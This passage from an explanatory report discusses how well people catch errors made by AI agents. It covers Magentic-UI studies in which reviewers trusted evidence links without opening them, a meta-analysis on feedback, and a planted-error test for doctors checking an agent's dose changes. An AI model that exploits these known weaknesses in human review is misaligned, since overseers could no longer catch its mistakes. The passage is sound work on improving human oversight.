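The studies of Magentic-UI are harder to reconcile with it. The new display linked every requirement to evidence, and people still missed 11 of 24 errors. In the earlier comparison of displays, some participants accepted wrong answers because they saw supporting evidence, and some didn't open all the screenshots. A link can therefore help people check an answer, but they may also trust the answer because the link is there, without opening it. The links also led only to evidence the agent had chosen.

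The distinction between persuasive text and checkable evidence is therefore well supported as a description of what an explanation must make possible, but much less so as a prediction of what people will do. No study here compared how many agent errors people stopped when given persuasive text with how many of the same errors they stopped when given checkable evidence.

People may need feedback to learn to use explanations. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 74 studies that compared people working with an AI to whichever of the two did better alone. With explanations but no feedback on the right answers, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse. With both explanations and feedback, it did 0.30 better, but the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, and only 24 of the 370 results came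 from such conditions. None of the studies varied the feedback, so other differences between them could explain the pattern.

Doctors in the practice would get little natural feedback, since a slightly wrong dose may never cause a noticeable symptom. Planted errors could give them immediate feedback and would also show whether an explanation helps them find errors. The practice could show some of the planted errors with the agent's usual summary and others with linked evidence, then compare how many the doctors stop in each group. It would also have to count the correct doses they refuse.

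In such a test, doctors would have to catch about 60 planted errors in a row to show a detection rate of at least 95% (by the 3/n rule). That would take about six and a half months with one planted error for every nine real dose changes. A doctor whose true detection rate is 96% would have only a 9% chance of catching all 60. Comparing two displays would take 16 months, because the practice would need about 75 planted errors for each display to reliably distinguish a detection rate of 80% from one of 95%. Several practices could share the work if their doctors used the same displays and saw a similar mix of errors.
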